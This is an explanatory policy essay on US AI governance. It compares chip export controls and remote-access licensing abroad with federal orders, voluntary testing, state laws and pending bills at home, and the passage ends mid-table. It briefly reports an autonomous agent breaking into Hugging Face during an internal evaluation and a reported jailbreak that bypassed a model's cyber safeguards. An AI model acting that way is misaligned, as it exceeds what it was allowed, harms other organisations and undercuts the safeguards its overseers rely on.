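# Can the United States demand AI safety commitments abroad without binding rules for its own frontier developers?

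## What is the charge, and what has the United States asked of other countries?

The United States controls exports of most of the advanced chips that companies use to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it can attach conditions to those exports. So far it has used that control mainly to keep computing power from China. It could also use it to make other countries adopt AI safety measures, which critics charge would be a double standard. They argue that the United States has no right to make other countries test, report on or limit the training of frontier AI models while federal law places few such duties on American developers. They also argue that other governments will not find a demand credible, or comply with it for long, if Washington does not apply it at home.

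The charge combines a claim that the United States has no right to make such demands with a claim that they won't work, and either could be true without the other. A government might lack standing, the right of a particular party to make a demand, and still get its way because it controls the supply of chips. It might also have standing but fail because it lacks credibility, the degree to which others believe that it means the demand and will keep its own side. Both claims assume that Washington makes safety demands of other countries, but most of its demands have been to keep American chips, and the use of them, from companies from a list of countries headed by China.

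### Chips, licences and leverage

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Laws often identify these models by how much computation was used to train them, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

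An advanced chip is a processor that performs a very large number of such operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) sold for data centres. Training takes large clusters of these chips, housed in data centres. Whoever controls the chips and the clusters therefore has a say in who can train, which is why the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* described American policy as a "chokepoint" strategy.

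The United States controls listed items by requiring an export licence to send them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. For each kind of item and destination, the Bureau announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case. A licence requirement is legally binding, meaning that a breach carries a penalty or another legal consequence. The requirement applies first to the seller, but the Bureau can make a licence conditional on what the recipient does. The recipient is the foreign state or company that obtains the chips.

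Factories outside the United States make many of these chips, but American export rules can still cover them through a provision called the foreign direct product rule. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an advanced chip made abroad falls under those rules if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also does if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is a product of such technology. Makers of advanced chips depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so the provision covers most of what they produce, wherever the buyer is. Washington's leverage comes from being able to set terms for a sale between two foreign companies.

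### Security conditions and safety conditions

A government with this leverage could ask a recipient for three kinds of AI safety commitments. It could require tests, for instance of whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen. It could require reports on large training runs or on incidents in which a model caused harm. It could also restrict training, by capping the computation used or by requiring developers to wait until certain safeguards exist.

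Export rules already contain duties to test and report, and already restrict training, but they usually cover different things from AI safety commitments. A January 2026 rule on the sale of certain chips to China makes independent, third-party testing in the United States a condition of export (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory tests the chip to verify its performance specifications, not an AI model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the recipient also needs physical security for the chips and customer checks that keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

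The recipient's customer checks are a security condition, a term meant to stop chips, computing power or model weights from reaching unauthorised users. A safety condition is meant to reduce harm from the AI system itself. For example, a licence might require the chip buyer to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and to notify a regulator of serious incidents. Such conditions are known mainly from proposals to tie chip exports to safety regulation.

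Limits on training can belong to either class. A rule that bars a Chinese company from training a large model on American chips restricts training, and the people who wrote it may well fear what the model could do. But the rule depends on who trains the model. It would let a trusted company train the same model with no precautions, and it would bar the Chinese company however many precautions it took. A ceiling on training that each developer could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards would depend on how the training is done.

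### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States made its most ambitious attempt to set terms for the rest of the world in the last days of the Biden administration. On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with looser requirements the more the US government trusted the destination and the buyer.

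Eighteen allies and partners stood at the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology* reported that the rule lifted restrictions on chip sales to them. Countries under an American arms embargo, China among them, stood at the bottom, and for them the existing restrictions continued. Most of the world fell in between and faced limits on quantity:

| Buyer | What it could obtain |
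|---|---|
| Any buyer with a small order | About 1,700 advanced GPUs without a licence |
| A company with trusted "national" status | Up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years |
| Buyers without trusted status | Up to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country |

Companies from allied nations could apply for a "universal" status that let them place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in other countries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this arrangement was meant to let companies expand abroad while keeping frontier training in the United States. So the rule aimed to influence where frontier training happened through quotas on hardware.

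Before a company in one of the 18 countries could receive chips without a licence, it had to sign a certification containing security terms. In AGORA's copy, the company promised not to pass the chips to a prohibited user and not to move them to any company based outside the 18 countries without the Bureau's permission. It also promised not to rent out the chips' computing power to train the most advanced closed models for such outside companies. Cloud providers were separately warned that if they helped an outside company train such a model, they should ask whether it meant to export the model, since they might otherwise be abetting a breach.

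The rule also placed the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 operations or more. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists three exemptions: published weights; closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model; and closed models built on published weights, provided the extra training stayed under 10^25 operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher. The Bureau believed that no existing model met the criteria. Sending controlled weights to any country would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most destinations outside the favoured group. The same rules would have applied to weights that foreign developers produced on American-controlled chips. Holders in the favoured countries would have had to store weights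 received without a licence in facilities that met listed security guidelines.

This control would have bound American developers too. A California company would have needed permission or an applicable exception to place its best closed model on servers abroad. But the rule would have applied only to moving the model's weights. The company could have trained the model at home and released it to the public through its own American servers without any test under this rule.

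Officials did use the word "safety" at the time. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the framework would open access to foreign recipients who agreed to "safety and security mitigations". But the promises in the certification all concern who can obtain chips or computing power, and the weight-storage terms guard against theft. Under the definitions used here, these are security conditions, even where they were motivated by fear of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

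Nvidia and the main technology trade association attacked the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as it appeared. The association's president, Jason Oxman, warned that it would fragment supply chains and put foreign buyers off American technology. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal took another eighteen months, and according to its text the rule had "never been enforced". The rule is therefore good evidence of what one administration was ready to ask of other countries, but provides no evidence of how they would have behaved under it.

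### The November 2026 rule

Once the Diffusion Rule was gone, a gap in the older controls mattered more. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly in the ranking of advanced-chip importers, well above where the size of their economies would suggest. The Bureau had once advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the export rules because they ship nothing to the user.

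The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reverses that position. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the Bureau still takes comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". A footnote explains that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, made this substitution. An "advanced SI model" in the rule is therefore an advanced AI model. The Bureau does not claim that the chips or the models exceed human abilities, and the new terms do not make any part of the rule a safety measure against superhuman systems.

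The central provision requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance (TPP) is the Bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. To find it, one takes the maker's figure for the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (a multiplication followed by an addition), in trillions per second, doubles it because each step counts as two operations, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved:

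TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

For the H100 this comes to about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, times 8, or 15,832. The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips to which the companies have access. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
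| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Bureau's threshold of 12 million TPP is far below what a company would need to train a frontier model in reasonable time. It corresponds to 1.5 × 10^18 eight-bit operations a second. A cluster of that size running nonstop at its theoretical peak would need about 770 days to reach 10^26 operations, and real clusters run well below their peak. The threshold is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. The Bureau mentions running advanced models, as well as training them, among the uses it wants to prevent.

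The companies in question are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes the group as 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24.

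Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Spain that plans to rent 800 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company. Although Spain is an ally and the tenant is an Irish firm, the sale needs a licence, because 800 H100s come to about 12.7 million TPP and the tenant's ultimate parent is in China. If the tenant took only 700, the total would be about 11.1 million and this provision would not apply. Renting out 400 chips at each of two sites that share their workloads would not avoid the rule, because it counts linked data centres together. The sale could also fall under the rule if the tenant were an independent Irish start-up that used the chips to train models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the Bureau reads access "for" a listed company to include training on its behalf.

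Liability depends on what the seller knows, and the rule makes ignorance hard to plead. The seller must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

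The duty continues after delivery. If the Spanish operator begins with European tenants and takes on the Chinese subsidiary a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the operator needs the licence even if it had no part in the original import. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain one. The Bureau will decide applications case by case, a milder standard than the presumption of denial it applies to direct sales of most advanced chips to the listed countries. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, so long as the supplier reports the arrangement.

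An older provision covers some smaller arrangements. Since 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company from a listed country. The Bureau now maintains that this always covered data centres where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half the total computing power, and it invites those who read the provision otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's assertions about past arrangements contestable. There is also doubt about the new provision. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had backed a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but went ahead although Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore narrow the new provision, which is the most far-reaching demand the United States now makes of foreign data centres.

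The new control applies only to chips that have left the United States. The National Law Review commentary observes that it therefore does not, by its terms, cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre. A foreign operator needs a licence for a service that, as far as this rule goes, an American data centre may sell freely.

### Five countries, and the United Arab Emirates

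The same rule imposes a separate licence requirement on advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies regardless of how the chips will be used. If a Malaysian hospital group wants advanced chips for its own research, its supplier needs a licence, even if the group has no Chinese customers. In reviewing applications, the Bureau considers national security, foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

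Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, provided the supplier files a monthly report. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), the report covers the parties and their parents, the destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It need not include anything about what the American company trains on the chips. According to WilmerHale, the exemption applies only to the licence for the five countries. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese firm still needs a licence.

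Some of the pressure falls on governments. The Commerce Department intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says these countries may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower standing in the export control system. This is the rule's clearest demand on foreign states themselves, and it concerns enforcement against diversion.

Law firms describe the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight list a licence requirement for the Emirates among the new ones in the November rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes it as carried over from a July 2026 rule, with a presumption that the Bureau will approve applications. The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports the second account. In it, the Bureau moved the country into a more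 favoured group for many kinds of goods but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. It exempted the Emirati government, a list of American AI companies with their local subsidiaries, and two AI companies based in the Emirates. Those two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval.

On the public record of that rule, the Emirates offered protection of technology in return. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that the Bureau based the upgrade partly on Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology and on the country's defence partnership with the United States. The rule's explanation focuses on Emirati trade controls and the American export control officer stationed in the Emirates. It also cites an AI cooperation framework that the two governments agreed in May 2025, but does not set out the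 terms.

### Which demands are real

The United States does restrict frontier training abroad. In the November rule, the Bureau says it aims to undermine the ability of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips, because such models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. AI safety researchers also worry about some of these harms, but the rule responds by denying computing power to particular companies. According to the Bureau's summary and the law firms' accounts, a licence does not depend on how carefully a company trains its models.

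Demands that other countries test their models or report safety incidents are much harder to find. The duties the Bureau and the firms describe are licences, customer checks, notices to recipients, and reports on shipments or the use of computing power. None requires anyone to evaluate a model or disclose an accident. These descriptions are strong evidence about the rule's main design but weaker evidence about its details, because the regulation runs to 132 pages and summaries written for exporters may omit a minor condition. The Bureau can also attach terms to an individual licence that are not in the published rule.

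It is less clear what the United States has asked of the Gulf states. The July rule does not settle whether the American-Emirati framework contains commitments on model testing or incident reports, since governments often put commitments into bilateral agreements that they leave out of regulations. If the framework does contain them, Washington has already made at least one safety demand of a foreign partner, and the charge would apply to an actual case.

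Without such a case, the charge as critics usually frame it concerns a demand that the United States may make in future. The security conditions are already in force, and they treat buyers of the same chips unequally. A Malaysian company needs a licence, while an American company next door needs only a supplier that files reports. Under the duties described, neither company has to show that the model it trains is safe.

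## What does the United States require of its own frontier developers?

No general federal law requires an American company to test a frontier model before release, report an accident involving one, or hold back a model that looks dangerous. Since January 2025, federal policy has relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Some states, chiefly California and New York, do impose binding duties, but the Trump administration has set out to override state AI laws it considers excessive.

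The federal government can still act forcefully against a single developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export law, which it also uses for chips, and two American models went offline within hours.

### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

The closest thing to a general federal duty was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which lasted less than fifteen months. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster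 capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report it.

A company had to hand over the results of its safety tests, but it did not need approval to release the model.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He later called it an "attempt to paralyze this industry". No other federal reporting requirement replaced the order's.

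Voluntary testing continued. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) entered into further testing agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements were weak because they did not provide for public access to the results and did not include every frontier company. A foreign government could not have used them to find out whether American models had passed a federal test.

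In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and said it would give selected partners early access so they could strengthen their defences. The White House then drafted an order on frontier models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump explained that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409.

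Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies first develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

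The arrangement is narrower than it first appears. The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release that CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* described. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

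The order also bars officials from citing its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Another clause expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that the agencies finished it in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the government selects models or what it does when a test goes badly.

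### Eighteen days in June

By June Anthropic had two new models, the publicly available Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the letter required a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world.

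Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's citizenship. Its older models stayed available.

The letter followed a hurried day of contacts. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that make them refuse certain requests. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and complained that the letter lacked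 specifics. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the government could use its models. Rasser concedes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, and that some would call the June letter retaliation. But he argues that whatever its motives, the government needed an established process for checking the evidence and choosing a proportionate response, even if it was right about the jailbreak.

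The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites makes this point about foreign users. The dispute resembles the one over renting chips remotely. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

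Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Rasser counts 18 days without public access to Fable 5. In a notice reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the following day.

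The remedy did not match the danger well. A jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool works for an American criminal as well as a foreign one, but the letter restricted access by nationality, because that is what export law regulates. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, it could have kept serving every American user without fixing the safeguard. The government responded to a concern about the model's behaviour by restricting who could use it, much as it does with chips.

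### A licensing system, or power without a rule?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It relies heavily on the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. On this view, no company that had watched the June shutdown would treat a government request as optional.

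Rasser argues that the United States has no system for reviewing frontier models. Because the government has no trusted way to evaluate a model and no graduated remedies, he says, it uses emergency export controls and private pressure. One company's unverified claim about a competitor can then determine what the public may use. He proposes a review agency with powers set by statute and would apply the same process to every developer whose model raised comparable questions.

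Rasser's account describes the law more accurately. In a licensing system, a rule identifies the products that need permission, applicants know what to submit, and officials decide by stated criteria that a court can review. The public record shows none of this for American frontier models. No published rule requires Google, for example, to apply for anything before releasing a new model.

The Center's account is more persuasive about how companies behave. OpenAI changed the launch of a major product without receiving an order, as one would expect if it thought it needed consent. But the evidence is one order and one request within a few weeks, both directed at models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI may also have cooperated for its own reasons, such as its business with the government. The case for a settled practice would be stronger if other developers had held back models on request,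 or if one had refused and faced consequences.

The Center also claims that the June letter starkly contradicted the executive order signed ten days earlier. The letter certainly contradicted the order's message, but the order's text is narrower. It only rules out reading the order's own section on frontier models as creating a licensing power, and Commerce claimed to be acting under export law.

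The episode weakens one version of the double-standard charge, that Washington leaves its own developers alone. The United States imposed a harsher restriction on an American company than any safety condition in its published chip rules. But it did so without a rule that a recipient country could copy. Officials have also never published a standard for restricting models, so a recipient country could not check whether Washington was treating American and foreign models alike.

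### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and sets out four layers of control, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) summarises:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether models break into systems unintentionally. (Alignment here means how far a model acts as its developers intend.)
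2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409, and it applies during training as well as before release. But its auditing is weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, so each company could choose its own evaluator and tests. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a report to a regulator or the public.

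The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. It proposes that every company training and deploying frontier models adopt the four layers, but only six have promised to. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

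Existing law may give the promises some effect. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that fails to keep them could face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors. Such a case would punish a company for misrepresenting its conduct, so it would be much harder to bring against a company that openly announced it was dropping the commitments, or against one that never signed.

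The Accord suggests that writing the four layers into law may make sense "over time." Until then, an American official who asks another country to require outside audits of its developers can cite only an American promise of such audits, not a requirement.

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents but adds no duty for developers. Arnold & Porter find no obligation on private parties, no penalty and no means of enforcement. The order binds only federal agencies, which must change their vocabulary, and the president's science adviser, who had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Mondaq's legal commentary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the order does not expressly address whether federal policy overrides state AI laws. A new definition could eventually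 change which products existing statutes cover, but only if Congress adopts it.

### State laws and the federal challenge to them

California and New York have imposed duties on frontier developers that the federal government has not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, has a similar design.

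| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

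Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must explain how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and must summarise those assessments when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer commits in its framework to testing whether each model could help with biological weapons, then releases one without that test, the state can seek a penalty. But the developer largely chooses its own tests and decides how much risk to accept. Neither state requires it to get approval before training or releasing a model.

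The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer subject to the heavier duties. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the published framework as evidence, may deter them more than fines. The duties are still binding, and they apply to the leading American developers, which do business in California wherever they train their models.

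The Trump administration regards such state laws as an obstacle. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and the states that passed them lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies must consider making grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI laws.

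The order names only one state law, a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination. But it also directs Commerce to identify laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. Opponents of SB 53 or the RAISE Act could argue that these laws do so, because both rely mainly on disclosure requirements.

The order cannot repeal state laws by itself. They stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, which Congress has so far been unwilling to do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

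One provision of the order could lead to a federal reporting duty. It calls for the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would replace conflicting state laws, so developers might have to report more than federal law now requires but less than California does.

The state laws complicate the charge that the United States would demand abroad what it does not require at home, because they impose binding safety duties on the leading American developers. A critic can still answer that the federal government, which would make the demands abroad, did not create these duties and is trying to weaken state regulation of AI. If it asked Malaysia to require incident reports within 15 days, it would be recommending California's policy while reserving the right to challenge that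 policy in court.

### The two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would create federal duties. By 1 December Congress had passed neither.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists its main duties as incident reporting, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

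This power would have provided a clearer basis for the June shutdown. The secretary would have had to find that Fable 5 presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and could then have restricted the model for all users or restricted only its dangerous functions. A narrow jailbreak probably would not have met that standard.

The bill's sponsors disagree about state laws. As introduced, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting, and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement,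 in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

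It covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing, at American cloud prices, and if an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model in its first year on the market, when people have had the least time to discover its faults.

The incident that preceded the bill may fall outside it too. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. A court might decide that an agent breaking into another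 company's systems is no longer part of a test, but it would still have to address the fact that the model was unreleased.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants a vote on his before then. The new Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and members of both parties support some duties for frontier developers. Crowell & Moring still consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Trump remains president and Congress would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. So far there are only draft bills, but a statute could give the United States something to offer in an international bargain.

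Other proposals go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest of these bills to limiting training itself. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it.

### Comparing the thresholds

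The FRONTIER Act would apply from 10^26 training operations, while the November export rule applies from 12 million TPP, a measure of computing speed. To compare the two thresholds, one can calculate how long a group of chips with a combined 12 million TPP would take to perform 10^26 operations.

Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for each other, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of that rate:

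758 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.5 years

The earlier figure of 770 days was based on 8-bit numbers and chips always running at their theoretical peak. Using 16-bit numbers halves the speed, and 40% utilisation makes the run another two and a half times as long. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, or 38 times the number at the export threshold.

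The two thresholds serve different aims, so the gap between them does not mean that Washington is 38 times stricter with foreigners. The FRONTIER Act is meant to identify the few developers whose models might cause a catastrophe, so its threshold is near the top of the range. The export rule is also meant to stop companies from listed countries running existing models, and a few hundred chips are enough to run them.

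Executive Order 14110 offers a closer comparison, because its threshold for clusters also measured speed. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the same 16-bit rate. Anyone who acquired a cluster of that size in the United States had to report it, until that requirement ended in January 2025. A supplier that equips a foreign data centre to serve a Chinese company must obtain a licence once the company has access to more than 758 H100s. The difference in size again reflects different aims, but the duties also differ, because the American owner only had to inform the government, while the foreign data centre's supplier needs its permission.

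### Duties at home and abroad

The table compares duties in the United States with those Washington imposes abroad through its published export rules. Every binding duty in the right-hand column is a security condition, so Washington currently requires no more model testing or safety incident reporting from other countries than federal law requires from American companies.

| | Federal duties at home | State duties at home | Duties abroad under published export rules |
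|---|---|---|---|
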